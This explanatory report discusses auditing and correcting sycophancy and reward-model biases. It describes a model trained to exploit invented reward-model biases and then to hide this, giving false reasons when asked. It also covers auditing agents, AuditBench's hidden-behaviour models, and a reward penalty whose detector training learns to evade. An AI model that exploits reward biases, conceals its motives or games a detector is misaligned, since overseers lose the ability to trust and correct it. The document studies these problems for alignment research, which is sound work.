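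Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places and answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. The model also exploited the five omitted biases more often after this training, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

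A developer should not rely on asking the model why it behaved as it did. In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis, then recommended documentaries and told the user to stay informed. When asked why it had added this ending, the model before the concealment training attributed it to biases in the reward models used in its training. Afterwards, it said it believed these were valuable suggestions. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried having the model write the user's side of a conversation or complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. In the original game, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, they almost never worked after the concealment training.

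Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, for example as it wrote an unnecessary decimal place. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects, so its activity alone would not prove that the model was exploiting a bias. They did not run another game with human teams, and don't know whether investigators would have used the feature to find the answer.

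Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the original game. An agent working alone solved it in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This favours the developer, since outsiders usually can't use either. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be lower elsewhere.

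Traits that appear in most answers are much easier to find than traits that appear only in certain contexts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with hidden behaviours, allowing up to ten guesses about each. The investigator readily found flattery through ordinary conversation, because the models flattered in nearly every answer. It often missed context-dependent behaviour, such as enthusiasm reserved for researchers at Anthropic, and it sometimes saw the right evidence but dismissed it as incidental. An offer of further help at the end of 90% of answers would be easy to notice, but the same habit might be missed if it appeared only in conversations with lonely users.

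These experiments are good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a trait and connect it to training, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the diagnosis. The researchers invented the biases and implanted the behaviour, so nobody had to find out whether real raters liked film recommendations or would have tired of them.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If people are indifferent to the offers but the reward model favours them, the reward model needs repair. The developer can add training pairs in which the answer with the offer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they could correct for length, jargon and vagueness together without reducing the reward model's general performance. If people do like the offers, removing them would mean overruling people's preferences, and the developer should treat that as a product decision.

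Closing an approval gap requires changing who rates the answers or how they rate them. Raters could have more time, use the answers before judging them, or see a week of answers at once. They could also rate only answers to prompts that other people wrote, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* expects to reduce sycophancy. The paper also says its findings support using feedback from explicit rules or AI models. But AI judges can favour flattery more than people do, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with the ones they tested.

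If a test or rubric rewards something its designers did not want, they need to correct it. Adding raters would not fix a rubric that gives a point for every closing offer. If people want the offers on reflection, or the company wants them for its own reasons, the company has a product decision to make, and might keep the offers, remove them or let users decide. OpenAI made a similar point after the GPT-4o update, when it wrote that for 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

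OpenAI's plans after that update addressed several possible causes. It said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts, and would let more users test models and give direct feedback before release. Changes to training could address the cause directly. Wider testing would help less if it measured the same thing as the A/B tests, in which users had preferred the sycophantic version. It would be more useful if users could try a version for longer or explain what was wrong with it.

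### A penalty for agreement

A developer who cannot correct the raters or the reward model can subtract a penalty from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. Let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it does not. The corrected reward is

r(y) − λ · A(y), where λ = max{0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)}

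As before, k is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the starting model's averages of e^(k·r) for answers with and without the trait. If every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.4 points higher than every correction, λ is 0.4 and the penalty exactly cancels the difference. If training would not increase agreement even without the penalty, λ is zero.

The penalty is minimal in that, among all models that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary training would have produced. It reduces the odds of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a confusing one. It does not make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start.

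The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it. Suppose that all corrections score 0.3 and that, of every ten agreeing answers, nine score 0 and one scores 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so under very light pressure no penalty is needed. But the necessary penalty λ rises from 0.19 at k = 1 to 1.24 at k = 5, because stronger training concentrates on the few agreeing answers with high scores.

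Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. So the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims, which keeps the average rate of agreement across those prompts from rising. Agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

To penalise a model for agreeing with false claims, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and must know which claims are false. Without that knowledge, the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The detector could be another language model, a small trained classifier or a measurement of the model's internal activity. Each can miss an answer that supports a false claim through selective emphasis without openly agreeing with it.

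Training will favour answers that the detector misses. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers agree with a false claim, all with a lead of 0.4 points, and that k is 10. Without a penalty, training raises their share to 86%. If the developer applies a penalty of 0.4 but the detector recognises only four-fifths of the agreeing answers, the ones it recognises fall from 8% to about 4% of all answers, so the penalty appears to have worked. However, the total share of agreeing answers rises from 10% to about 57%, nearly all in the form that the detector misses.

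*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* did not train a model with its penalty. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. It leaves for future work the harder question of whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder corrections do.

The same formula applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including the closing offer. An offer in the last sentence is much easier to detect than tacit agreement, so penalising it should be more reliable. The developer would still need to check whether the model had moved its offers to the second-to-last sentence.
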